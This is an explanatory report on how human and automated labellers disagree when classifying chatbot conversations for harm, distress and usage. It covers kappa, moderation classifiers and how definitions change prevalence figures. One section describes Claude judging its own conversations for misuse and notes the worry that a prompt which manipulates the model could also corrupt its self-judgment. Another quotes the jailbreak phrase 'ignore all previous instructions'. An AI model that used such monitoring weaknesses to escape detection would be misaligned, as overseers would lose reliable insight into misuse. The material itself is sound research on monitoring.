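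*The Kappa Coefficient and the Prevalence of a Diagnosis* (2018) argues that researchers should never report kappa alone, and *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ* recommends reporting agreement on positives and on negatives separately. The simplest remedy is to publish the four counts, which let readers calculate any of these measures and both flagging rates. They can then see what produced figures such as the 94% raw agreement and kappa of 0.65 in a RAND study of chatbot conversations. With more than two labellers, an average can obscure the same problem, so *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* advises checking each category's contribution separately.

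### How often people agree about AI conversations

OpenAI's clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a model's response was desirable. They were not judging whether users were in distress. Their disagreement therefore affects the reliability of OpenAI's finding that its updated GPT-5 gave 39–52% fewer undesired responses than the older GPT-4o, but it can't be used to assess the accuracy of OpenAI's estimates of how common distress is among users.

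OpenAI calls the clinicians' reliability "fair", but the percentages alone are not enough to calculate kappa. Agreement of 71–77% would give a kappa of 0.42–0.54 if each clinician found half the responses desirable, but 0.09–0.28 if each found 80% desirable. The clinicians also reviewed responses about serious mental health situations, on which experts probably disagree more than on ordinary conversations.

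For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji and colleagues asked people to label WildChat messages and compared their labels with those of the five classifiers. A tutorial, *Inter-Annotator Agreement*, reproduces the results from the study's appendix. The first two kappa columns show Fleiss' kappa before and after adding the model as a labeller. The last shows Cohen's kappa between the model and the label that most people chose.

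| Classifier | Messages | People only | People and model | Model and most common human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work or not | 149 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Asking, Doing or Expressing | 149 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Topic, in broad groups | 149 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Work activity, 332 kinds | 100 | 0.34 | 0.47 | – |
| Work activity, 41 broader kinds | 100 | 0.33 | 0.47 | – |
| User satisfaction | 149 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

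People fell well short of full agreement even on whether a message was for work. The samples were small, so the figures are imprecise. The model's figure of 0.83, for example, has a 95% interval of 0.72 to 0.92.

In the two rows for work activities, people's agreement stayed the same when the 332 kinds were merged into 41. Merging should have raised it if they had mostly confused closely related activities, so they must often have disagreed about the broad kind of activity. There is no most common label for these messages because only two people labelled them. Adding the model as a third labeller raised the group's kappa from 0.34 to 0.47, which means the model's kappa with each person must have averaged about 0.53, higher than the kappa between the two people.

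User satisfaction is the weakest of the five. The classifier looked for signs in the user's next message that the answer had been good or bad, and returned "unknown" if it found none. People agreed with each other on these labels only slightly more often than chance would predict. The rare-category problem may explain part of the low kappa if most messages were "unknown". Even so, the result gives little support to the study's finding that good interactions outnumbered bad ones by more than four to one in July 2025. Chatterji and colleagues also compared the classifier with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that some users gave, which is a more direct test because those users knew whether they were satisfied.

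Studies of distress report moderate to substantial agreement. In *Between Help and Harm* (2025), which sorts messages into types of mental health crisis, the average kappa between human experts was 0.55. When one expert labelled a message as an anxiety crisis, another labelled it as no crisis about half the time. A count of anxiety crises would therefore depend heavily on which expert labelled the messages.

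An average across categories can hide large differences. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61 among people and a kappa of 0.57 between a language model and the human majority. The model had flagged half of the 560 messages in this test, so rare categories were much more common than in the full logs. Because two categories were especially sensitive, two of the researchers then read every message that the model had flagged for them. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts (85%) but only 82 of 133 for violent thoughts (62%). *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compares three language models with a human consensus on seven criteria for replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The average kappa was 0.66, but for single criteria it ranged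 from 0.34 to 1.

The choice of sample can reverse which labeller agrees more with a model. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two of the authors judged whether a chatbot had completed the user's task in 300 WildChat conversations, 100 for each of the three labels a model had assigned: completed, partially completed and not completed. They agreed with each other on 62% of conversations, with a kappa of 0.25. Many of their disagreements were over conversations with no task, such as one where the user typed "Hi" and the chatbot offered help. The first author agreed with the model on 52% of the sample and the second on 39%. When they reweighted the sample to match WildChat as a whole, the estimates became 72% for the first author and 81% for the second. The order probably changed because the second author was more willing to call a conversation completed, and the model gave that label to most of WildChat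 but only a third of the sample.

### Is human agreement a ceiling for models?

Researchers often treat agreement between people as an upper limit on a model's accuracy. They reason that if two experts agree on 82% of conversations, no model can be right about more than 82% of them.

Errors in the reference labels limit a model's measured accuracy without limiting its actual accuracy. Suppose that a category covers half of all conversations, and that each reviewer labels 90% of them correctly, with independent mistakes. Two reviewers would agree 82% of the time, because both would be right on 81% of conversations and both wrong on 1%. A model that made no mistakes would agree with each reviewer 90% of the time. The majority of three such reviewers would be right 97% of the time, so a perfect model would score 97% against it.

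The ChatGPT study's results are similar to those in the example, where the reviewers' kappa with each other is 0.64 and a model that is right 94% of the time would reach 0.83 with the majority of three. For the study's work classifier, the reviewers' kappa with each other was 0.66 and the model's kappa with their majority was 0.83. The model may have been more accurate than any one of the people who checked it, but the 0.83 alone cannot prove this, because a majority contains fewer stray mistakes than one person's labels. It is fairer to compare the model with individuals, and adding it to the group raised kappa only from 0.66 to 0.68.

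The calculation also assumes that people and models make their mistakes independently. If every reviewer took the tenant's remark for a figure of speech, they would agree perfectly, and a model that correctly flagged it would be marked wrong. Models can share mistakes too. *Jawboning the Fed* (2026), which sorts statements about US monetary policy, reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74 among three models and 0.49 among human reviewers. It warns that higher agreement does not necessarily make the models more reliable, since they received identical instructions and may have learned the same errors from overlapping training data. Methods that estimate error rates without reference labels must make some assumption about shared mistakes.

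When no single label is correct, human disagreement limits how often a model can agree with people. If 70% of competent reviewers would flag the tenant and 30% would not, no yes-or-no answer can match more than 70% of them. A model can still agree with reviewers more often than they agree with each other, because two reviewers picked at random would agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

### Disagreement as a difference of judgement

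Reidsma and Carletta note in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* that human labels can diverge so far that they "make one question whether there is one correct answer". In such cases a majority vote discards information about how people see the conversation. Discussions of agreement usually treat differences between labellers as noise that clearer instructions or a majority vote should remove.

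Some evidence suggests that personal differences explain part of the disagreement. Prolific, a company that sells access to human raters, tried to predict which of two chatbot responses a person would prefer, using the length, structure and judged quality of the conversation. Its accuracy stalled at about 66%. Prolific suspects that the rest depends on each person's style of judgement and psychology. However, the company benefits commercially if models cannot replace human raters, and careless choices could also explain the shortfall. If personal differences do affect answers, the choice of raters matters. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) criticises public voting sites for relying on anonymous volunteers who do not represent the wider population.

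Preferences between responses are also more personal than most labels. People can reasonably differ about whether a joke is hostile, but much less about whether a message asks for a lethal dose. A provider can test why its reviewers disagree by having them label the same conversations again some weeks later. Reviewers who repeat their own labels but still differ from each other probably hold different views or read the rule differently. If their own labels change, much of the disagreement is noise.

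Storing every reviewer's label, rather than only the majority's, preserves disagreement and can change a prevalence figure considerably. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 conversations, 90% of reviewers would flag each of 10 conversations, 30% would flag each of another 50, and nobody would flag the rest. A majority vote gives a prevalence of 1%. The average share of reviewers who flag a conversation is 2.4%, because the 50 disputed conversations now count in part. The majority vote estimates how many conversations most reviewers consider harmful, while the average estimates how often a randomly chosen reviewer would see harm. A provider must still decide yes or no on an account ban, but if it has kept the individual labels, it can treat the 50 disputed conversations more cautiously than the 10 on which nearly everyone agrees.

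## How often automated labellers disagree about the same conversation

Automated labellers that classify the same conversations have disagreed on anywhere from 0.04% to more than 25% of them. Most of the large disagreements come from differences in what the labellers are meant to detect and how strict they are. Chance variation between runs of the same labeller matters less, except on borderline cases.

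### A word list and a moderation model

In one of the largest comparisons, Zeng and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation classifier and a word list on 1.5 million user messages. The classifier has eleven categories, which cover sexual content, violence, self-harm, harassment and hate. It flags 3.65% of the messages when all eleven categories are included, and the word list flags 2.12%. At least one of the two flags 4.96%, so both flag about 0.8% (2.12 + 3.65 − 4.96).

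The two labellers therefore disagree on about 4% of messages. Kappa is only about 0.26 because nearly all of their agreement is on messages that neither flags. It falls to 0.12 if only the classifier's harassment and hate categories count.

The classifier misses pressure that contains no toxic words, such as "ignore all previous instructions" or a string of aggressive demands. The word list misses toxic material that a user requests politely or directs at someone other than the chatbot, such as a racist joke. In one common template, users told the chatbot to speak as a member of some group and say something toxic. Zeng and colleagues checked 223 messages that only the classifier had flagged for harassment or hate, and just 8.1% were aimed at the chatbot.

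They used such checks to estimate how many messages really mistreated the chatbot, leaving out the classifier's other categories. The last column multiplies the first two:

| Flagged by | Messages | Share confirmed | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,263 |
| Classifier only | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,073 |
| Both | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,134 |
| Total | 44,999 | 29.9% | 13,470 |

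The estimate is 0.90% of all messages, less than a third of the 3.0% that were flagged. The word list's flags were no more reliable when the classifier also flagged the message, perhaps because jailbreaks, the list's most accurate category, seldom contain anything toxic. The checks used slightly different questions for each group, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. A language model did most of the checking. One of the researchers relabelled 107 items without seeing the model's answers, and the two sets of labels matched on 83–100% of them, depending on the task.

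The 0.90% leaves out cases that both labellers missed. Four of the 29 unflagged messages were missed cases, which is 14%, with a 95% interval of 5.5% to 31%. If even 5.5% of all unflagged messages were cases, they would outnumber the estimated cases in the table by more than five to one. But a sample of 29 is too small to establish that rate for all unflagged messages, especially as it may not have been random.

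### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Anthropic in which Claude labels its own conversations, so the labeller shares much more with the system it monitors. After each reply, a short instruction prompts Claude to state whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. Claude also gives a one-sentence reason.

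The method needs little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation and the results are still in memory. It adds less than 2% to the computation, according to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of Anthropic's post. Having a separate model reread everything can take almost a quarter as much computation as running the chatbot.

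On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. The two labellers therefore disagreed more often about less serious cases. Suppose the false positive rate is also measured against the stronger classifier's labels, and that classifier flags 100 of 100,000 conversations. Self-assessment would flag 78 of those 100, plus 999 of the other 99,900. The labellers would agree on 99% of conversations, but the estimated prevalence would be 1.1% from self-assessment and 0.1% from the stronger classifier.

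These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, not error rates. If the stronger classifier wrongly flags a security lesson and Claude correctly passes it, the comparison counts that as a case Claude missed. If both overlook a coded request, the comparison counts no error. Training also makes Claude's self-assessments more likely to repeat the stronger classifier's mistakes. 凤凰网 reports that Claude learned the task from assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and was then rewarded partly for giving priority scores close to that model's.

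Two further tests suggest that Claude learned more than a list of forbidden subjects. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, detection of those harms barely fell, and for fraud it stayed above 80%. Larger models also detected far more violations, with the share caught at a 1% false positive rate rising from about 16% to 96% across four sizes. The 96% and the 78% for Fable 5 probably come from different test sets or different models, so the difference between them isn't evidence of improvement.

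The best evidence that self-assessment has independent value is the large-scale misuse it has revealed since June 2026, which Zhang and colleagues report no other method had identified. In one investigation it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, all from a single business customer, and Anthropic passed the evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September it led to the discovery of a group that was using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams. It also found attempts to extract Claude's reasoning to train other models. These finds show that the older classifiers missed serious cases, but their miss rate is unknown because nobody knows how many cases every tool missed.

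O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the same model both answers a request and judges it. A prompt that persuades Claude to help with a fraud may also persuade it that the fraud was harmless. A separate classifier can also be misled by the same text, but it hasn't just agreed to help. O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with fixed controls that a model cannot bypass. Anthropic uses the flags for later review, not to block replies as they happen.

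### Clio's concern ratings and Anthropic's classifiers

Two years earlier, Anthropic had compared two of its own labellers on groups of conversations rather than individual ones. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how concerning the conversations in a random sample of consumer use were, from 1 to 5. For each group that Clio had formed, they compared the average rating with the share of conversations that Anthropic's enforcement classifiers flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

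The correlation between two labellers' flag rates across groups of conversations can be much higher than their agreement about individual conversations. If both labellers flag 10 of the 100 conversations in one group and 50 of the 100 in another, their rates match even if they flag completely different conversations. Correlation also ignores differences in level, so two labellers' rates can correlate perfectly even if one's prevalence estimate is twice the other's in every group.

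The comparison was more useful for finding particular mistakes. In groups with low concern but many flags, Tamkin and colleagues found résumés, ordinary programming questions about networks or security, and requests for help choosing profile pictures. They suggest the classifiers flagged résumés because these contain so much personal information, which also appears in forbidden attempts to track or target someone. The classifiers had probably learned a feature that accompanies the harm, and such a mistake affects every résumé in the same way.

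Other groups showed the opposite pattern, with high concern and too few flags. The classifiers flagged 60% of the conversations in a group about writing an "uncensored novel" with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group about unconstrained roleplay on sensitive themes. The unflagged conversations may not all have been violations, because a group's description may not fit every conversation in it, as Tamkin and colleagues warn, and some of the roleplay may have been permissible. But if the two groups contained similar shares of violations, the gap suggests that the classifiers were less sensitive to harm inside interactive fiction.

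### Moderation models and prompted models on public conversations

Prompted models disagree less than these specialised tools when they receive the same written rule. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), Berlin and Swanda of Cisco had six language models label WildChat conversations for harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. For each category, the researchers sampled 200 conversations that an earlier system had flagged as suspect and 1,000 that it had labelled harmless, then weighted the results to match the true mix of traffic. Each model gave separate labels for whether anyone intended harm and whether harmful material appeared.

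The table shows how often five of the models disagreed with the sixth, Claude Opus 4.6, about harmful material. The short definition was a paragraph, while the detailed one was a document with rulings on borderline cases, which was more than 300 lines long for harassment.

| Disagreements with Claude Opus 4.6 per 1,000 conversations | Harassment, short definition | Harassment, detailed | Hate speech, short definition | Hate speech, detailed |
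|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.1 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.2 | 1.5 | 12.1 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 42.2 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 66.2 | 6.8 | 8.1 | 4.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 29.3 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 2.4 |

Under the short definition of harassment, GPT-5.4 disagreed with Claude nine times as often as Gemini did. Gemini and Claude may have filled the gaps in that definition in the same way, but that does not make their reading correct. Hate speech produced fewer disagreements, probably because attacks on people over a protected characteristic are easier to define in a sentence. Many of the figures are imprecise; the 47.2, for example, has a margin of about 13 either way.

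As with raw agreement, a low disagreement rate is easy to reach when a category is rare, so readers need to know how often each labeller flags the category to judge whether 1.5 disagreements per 1,000 is good.

Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini still disagreed 191 times under the detailed definitions, counting both questions. Berlin and Swanda checked a random sample by hand and found that most disagreements were over ambiguous conversations. The models cited different rules from the same document. At least 30 disagreements involved roleplay about real people, and at least 20 involved a slur in an educational discussion, where one rule called for a flag and another for an exception. The researchers could often settle a case only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user. The three models were still unanimous more often than three people who applied the same definitions to a set of test prompts.

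The makers of ready-made moderation models fix the categories, so users can't make the models agree by giving them shared definitions. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models on 258 transcripts of counselling sessions between people. OpenAI's model flagged 2%, Google's ShieldGemma 1%, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 28%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags were for "Specialized Advice", a category that covers medical, legal and financial advice and has no counterpart in OpenAI's list. Without those flags, its rate would have been close to 3%. Kim and colleagues tried giving the models each other's definitions, but the results were not meaningful, because a classifier such as OpenAI's can return only the labels it was built with.

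Llama Guard flagged the most responses but was hardly more accurate than the other models. Of the counsellor responses that two of the researchers labelled harmful, Llama Guard flagged 34%, OpenAI's model 9% and ShieldGemma 3%. But Llama Guard's balanced accuracy, the average of its sensitivity and specificity, was only 0.51. This implies a false positive rate of about a third, so it flagged harmless responses almost as often as harmful ones. Counselling between people also differs from a conversation with a chatbot, and the models may perform better on the material they were designed for.

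Moderation models and general models do equally badly on some subjects. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested both on reclaimed slurs, words that members of an insulted group use about themselves. Kappa with human labels ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the models, and neither kind of model was consistently better. For one slur, agreement was above chance for some model families and below chance for others. Agreement below chance suggests that a model relies on a feature that tends to accompany the opposite label. However, OpenAI's moderation model scores harassment and hate, while the human labels separated reclaimed from derogatory uses, so part of the disagreement again comes from labelling different things.

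### Running the same labeller twice

A language model can return different labels for the same text because it normally chooses each word partly at random. Kim and colleagues ran each moderation model five times on every transcript. Only a few results changed, usually by gaining or losing a secondary category while the overall decision stayed the same. Random variation therefore cannot explain why Llama Guard flagged 28% and ShieldGemma 1%.

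Studies of models that choose the better of two chatbot answers have measured repeatability more closely. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 14 models on two sets of questions and reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84 to 0.99 between repeated runs. But a repeatable verdict can still depend on something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers. On one set, Qwen 3 8B had an alpha of 0.98 between runs, yet it changed its verdict on 37% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order. Gemini 3.1 Pro was equally repeatable and changed its verdict on 2%.

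An average can also hide a few very unstable cases. The two models in *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) changed about 14% of their verdicts when the researchers ran them again. On eight of the 29 questions, each model changed more than 20% of its verdicts, and on one question GPT-4.1-mini changed 56%. A misuse labeller may change its verdicts less often overall, because recognising a request for a weapon is probably easier to do consistently than choosing between two acceptable answers. Its changes should still be concentrated in borderline conversations.

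Repeated runs make it possible to split a disagreement into a random and a systematic part. Suppose labeller A flags a conversation in a share p of its runs and labeller B in a share q, with independent runs. The chance that they disagree is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)².

The term 2p(1 − p) is the chance that two runs of A give different labels, and 2q(1 − q) is the same chance for B. Their average is the random part of the disagreement between A and B, and (p − q)² is the systematic part. If A flags the tenant in 60% of runs and B in 90%, they disagree 42% of the time. Of that, 33 percentage points are random and 9 are systematic. If A flags a résumé in 95% of runs and B in 5%, they disagree 90.5% of the time, and 81 points of that are systematic. Averaging each part over a sample of conversations gives the random and systematic parts for the whole sample.

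Berlin and Swanda ran each model once and argued that a model's variation between runs could not exceed the variation between models. The formula supports this only for the average of two models' variation between runs, so one model could vary by up to twice as much as the two differ from each other. Under the detailed definition, GPT-5.4 and Claude disagreed on 1.0 conversations per 1,000 about whether anyone intended harassment, so the expected disagreement between two runs of either model is at most about 2 per 1,000.

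Running a labeller several times and taking the majority label reduces random errors but not systematic ones, which it may hide by making a wrong label look stable.

### Context length, style, language and strictness

The amount of text a labeller is given systematically affects its labels. The moderation classifier in the study by Zeng and colleagues labelled single messages, so it would have received the tenant's request for a formal letter without the remark before it. Their word list had the opposite problem with long messages, where pasted text triggered it, so they excluded most matches in the middle of any message longer than 800 characters. This rule removed between 21% and 25% of the flags for profanity, insults, threats and sexual coercion, and some of those removed may have been correct.

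Truncating messages can also distort the checks. The language model that checked the word list's flags received only the first 600 characters of each message. In 13% of its checks, the words that had triggered the flag came after that point. Excluding those checks raised the share of confirmed flags from 37.6% to 40.0%.

Style can change a label even when the content stays the same. *Style Over Substance* (2026) describes changing the style of chatbot replies, for example by putting a refusal before an answer that still gives the harmful information. The same change reversed 19.9% of one model's safety verdicts and 0.4–3.5% of other models' verdicts. Two people reviewed 145 of the replies and agreed that the content had not changed in any of them. The first model's instructions already warned about refusals followed by harmful details, but shorter instructions to ignore tone and grade only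 the usable harmful content cut its reversal rate to 1.7%.

Language has a similar effect, and its size depends on the category. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) used Google Translate to translate benchmark questions and chatbot answers from English into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. Six models then judged whether each answer was safe. For answers about violence and other overt harms, alpha between a model's labels in the six languages was at least 0.75 for four of the models. For advice in regulated fields such as finance, alpha was no higher than 0.58 for any model where it could be calculated. Command-A's labels for such advice matched across languages 98.7% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.09 because it called nearly every answer safe. Translation errors may account for some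 of the differences between languages.

In the same study, models given the same instructions differed in how strictly they labelled. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give advice in regulated fields, while the other five models did not. Gemma 3 rated 13% of the questions as safe, compared with 45–81% for the other models. It rated most of the remaining questions as open to both good and bad uses.

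Such differences affect published figures. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measures how often a chatbot's decision to refuse a harmful request changes between repeated attempts. Based on one model's labels, the chatbot changed its decision on 32% of prompts, compared with 27.3% based on another's. The agreement between the two labellers, corrected for chance, was 0.62 (kappa).

The direction of the disagreements helps show whether one labeller is stricter or the two detect different things. If one is only stricter, it should flag nearly everything the other flags, and more. GPT-5.4 Nano comes close to this pattern, as it was the one that flagged in 93% of its disagreements with Claude Opus 4.6. Berlin and Swanda found that it reacted to harmful keywords and skipped the exceptions, for example by treating fictional characters as real targets. The word list and the moderation classifier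 do not fit the pattern, because the list alone flagged about 19,500 messages and the classifier alone about 42,500. Changing the classifier's threshold would not reconcile them, because many of the list's jailbreaks contain nothing toxic for the classifier to score.

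## How definitions and units of counting change the result

In *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran two toxicity detectors on chatbot conversations that users had shared through public links. Detoxify, an open-source classifier, flagged 4.1% of user messages, and OpenAI's moderation model flagged 2.9%. On WildChat, the same two tools had flagged 8.12% and 6.05%. The two detectors' rates differed by a factor of about 1.4. Some of that gap may come from the languages covered, because the researchers ran Detoxify only on the languages it supports, about 73% of the collection. Changing the definition, the unit of counting or the denominator can alter a figure much more than this, even with the same labeller.

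### One classifier and two definitions

The clearest example is the RAND study of mental health conversations that epocrates summarised, *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It used 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat-4.8M, a larger version of WildChat. A language model scored each conversation 0, 1 or 2 on four scales: how central mental health was, how far the user was seeking help, how much diagnostic or treatment language appeared, and how severe any distress was. The researchers then counted the same scored conversations under two definitions.

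| | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | An identifiable real person explicitly seeks help for a psychological problem | Mental health is at least a minor or peripheral subject |
| Conversations | 1,317 | 30,394 |
| Prevalence | 0.21% | 4.90% |
| 95% interval | 0.20–0.22% | 4.84–4.95% |

The broad definition gives a figure 23 times as high as the narrow one. It would include a psychology student's essay on depression or a novelist's scene about a panic attack, which the narrow definition would exclude. The intervals are narrow because they cover only sampling error, not labelling errors or doubt about which definition is appropriate.

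To validate the classifier, two of the researchers independently labeled 370 randomly selected conversations as related to mental health or not. They disagreed on 22, for a raw agreement of 94% and a kappa of 0.65. A third researcher, who did not know their labels, settled those 22. The classifier had a sensitivity of 87%, a specificity of 95% and a precision of 67% against the resulting labels.

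It is unclear which of the two prevalence figures this validation supports. The published rates imply that the reviewers found about 39 mental health conversations among the 370 and that the classifier flagged about 50, or 13.5%. But under the broad definition, the classifier flagged only 4.90% of the full dataset, so a random sample of 370 should contain about 18 flagged conversations and would almost never contain 50. Either the reviewers checked classifications made under a looser definition, or their sample came from a different mix of conversations. The published error rates may therefore not apply to the 4.90% figure. This matters for any attempt to correct that figure, because a false positive rate of 5% would by itself produce about that many flags. The reviewers did not check the narrow definition separately, and a random sample of 370 would contain, on average, less than one conversation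 that met it.

The population is also unclear. The article's abstract describes a study of how often adolescents discuss mental health with chatbots, but its methods do not separate adolescents from adults, so 4.90% is not a rate for teenagers.

McBain and colleagues recommend that future studies report three levels separately: crises, conversations framed in clinical terms, and broader emotional or interpersonal conversations. Each calls for a different response. Providers need crisis detection reliable enough to trigger safeguards, while the broadest level is more useful for studying emotional dependence. A law that imposed duties on "mental health conversations" without specifying which level it meant could cover 23 times as many conversations under one reading as under another.

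### Broad categories and overlapping labels

A broad category can also hide a kind of use. *AI Fiction in the Wild* points out that recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention erotic or pornographic conversations, although other evidence shows that people have them. The companies may have put them into a general category such as content creation. If so, the labels could all be correct and the reports would still not show how common such conversations are.

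Results also depend on whether a conversation can have more than one label. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from a panel of volunteers in the United States, assigns each conversation to its main subject. Health is the largest subject, at about 10% of conversations. A conversation about a work contract that turns briefly to the user's insomnia would presumably count only as work. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) allows several labels per conversation, and in its WildChat sample the shares for seven of the task types alone add up to 207%. Under that rule, a side remark can count as much as the main request, so two studies that both report 10% for health may have found very different amounts of conversation about it.

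Berlin and Swanda's definitions also separate whether a user intended harm from whether harmful material appeared. A user who asks for a defamatory message about a colleague and gets a refusal shows intent, but the conversation contains no harmful content. A user who asks for a summary of an abusive forum thread may receive harmful content without intending harm. A "harassment rate" could therefore count the requests made with harmful intent, the harmful material or either.

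### Users, conversations and messages

The same log gives different percentages depending on whether an analyst counts users, conversations or messages. Suppose 1,000 users have 5,000 conversations in a week and send 26,000 messages. Two of the users mention suicidal thoughts, in three conversations and eight messages altogether. The prevalence is 0.2% of users, 0.06% of conversations and 0.03% of messages, and all three figures are correct.

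OpenAI published both user and message figures in October 2025:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 7 |
| Suicide-related signs | 0.15% | 0.05% | 3 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 5 |

The two suicide figures differ in definition as well as unit. The user figure covers "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". The message figure also covers implicit indicators and suicidal ideation, which means thinking about suicide without necessarily planning it. If OpenAI had applied the broader message definition to users, the user figure would have been at least 0.15% and probably higher, so the ratio of 3 is probably too low. The tenant's remark about not carrying on might count towards the message figure but not the user figure.

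A sign that is rare per message becomes more common per user because each user sends many messages, and one is enough to count that user. If every message had the same independent probability p of showing the sign, the share of users with at least one such message among n would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which is close to n × p when p is small. ChatGPT's 700 million or so weekly users sent about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, according to the figures that *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes from OpenAI. That is about 26 messages per user. With p at 0.01%, about 0.26% of users would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week.

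OpenAI's figure is 0.07%, about a quarter of that, because the messages are not spread evenly. A person in a manic episode may send several messages that show it, and most people send none. If k is the average number of such messages per affected user, then

share of users = share of messages × n / k.

For psychosis and mania, this gives a k of about 3.7. The estimate is rough because the message figure has only one significant digit, and rounding alone would allow anything from just under 2 to about 6. Still, it shows why nobody can convert a message rate into a user rate without knowing how concentrated the messages are. A few people who return every day can produce the same message rate as a much larger group who each mention a problem once, though the two groups need different kinds of help.

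The length of the counting period matters for a similar reason. OpenAI has published only a weekly figure for users who show signs of psychosis or mania, 0.07%. For a fixed group of users, the yearly figure could be almost anywhere from 0.07%, if the same people showed signs every week, to about 3.6% (52 × 0.07%), if entirely different people did each week.

A count of flagged users is also more likely to include heavy users by mistake. Suppose a labeller wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless messages, and a user is counted after a single flag. Someone who sends five harmless messages a week has a 0.05% chance of being wrongly counted that week, while someone who sends 500 has a chance of nearly 5%. The count could therefore rise just because people were writing more. A provider could reduce this effect by requiring several flagged messages before counting a user, but it would then miss people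 who mention a plan only once.

Published figures can seem irreconcilable partly because they use different units. McBain and colleagues contrast OpenAI's 0.01% of messages with a survey by Common Sense Media, a children's media charity, in which 72% of teenagers had used a chatbot as a companion. Both figures could be right, because the survey counts people who have ever done something common, while OpenAI counts messages in one week that suggest a medical emergency.

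The unit of counting may matter much less for everyday tasks. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues) matched a million Claude conversations to tasks in a US government list of occupations and found similar results when counting accounts instead of conversations. Many different people ask for help with code or essays, so a few heavy users cannot dominate the count as easily as they could for a rare harm.

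### Which conversations are in the denominator

Companies' usage reports often cover only part of their traffic, and leaving out some conversations raises the apparent share of the rest. Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* describes an attempt to measure this effect with data from outside the companies. The AI Observatory, a project led by researchers at Stanford and MIT, combined 24,521 conversations from seven existing datasets. About 5,000 users had agreed to share these conversations, which they held with 52 models. The Observatory found that Anthropic's filter for work-related use removes 48% of them.

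The filter removes 48% of conversations, so if it keeps every conversation in a category, that category's share rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − 0.48), or 1.9. A use that makes up 10% of all conversations becomes 19% of those that remain. Conversations about loneliness or a family crisis seldom involve work, so a filter that suits a study of the economy would remove many of the conversations needed to study distress.

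The 48% may not apply to Claude's own traffic. Anthropic argues that public datasets lean towards casual use, in which case a filter for work would remove a larger share of them than of Claude's traffic. Its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) puts personal use at around 35% of conversations in the Claude chat product and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office tasks. If the filter removed 35%, the factor would be 1.5 instead of 1.9. The report also finds that personal use rises sharply at weekends, so the result can depend on which days are sampled.

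Anthropic and OpenAI also define work differently, which adds to the uncertainty. Anthropic has a separate category for coursework, while the work classifier in OpenAI's study offered only yes or no. A student's programming assignment is coursework under Anthropic's scheme and would probably be non-work under OpenAI's. The study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also called *How People Use ChatGPT*, applied both companies' categories to the same donated conversations. Because it used the same categories, any difference between its results and a company's must come from the users or from how the labellers applied the categories.

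Automated traffic can enlarge a denominator without anyone noticing. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* found huge spikes in the later data of WildChat-4.8M, caused by many prompts that used identical templates for tasks such as translation, so its analysis stops at September 2024. McBain and colleagues used the same collection, and their article does not mention removing such prompts. If templated prompts made up 30% of their conversations and none concerned mental health, the share of the remaining conversations meeting the broad definition would be 7.0% instead of 4.90%. The 23-fold gap between the definitions would stay the same, because both figures would rise by the same proportion.

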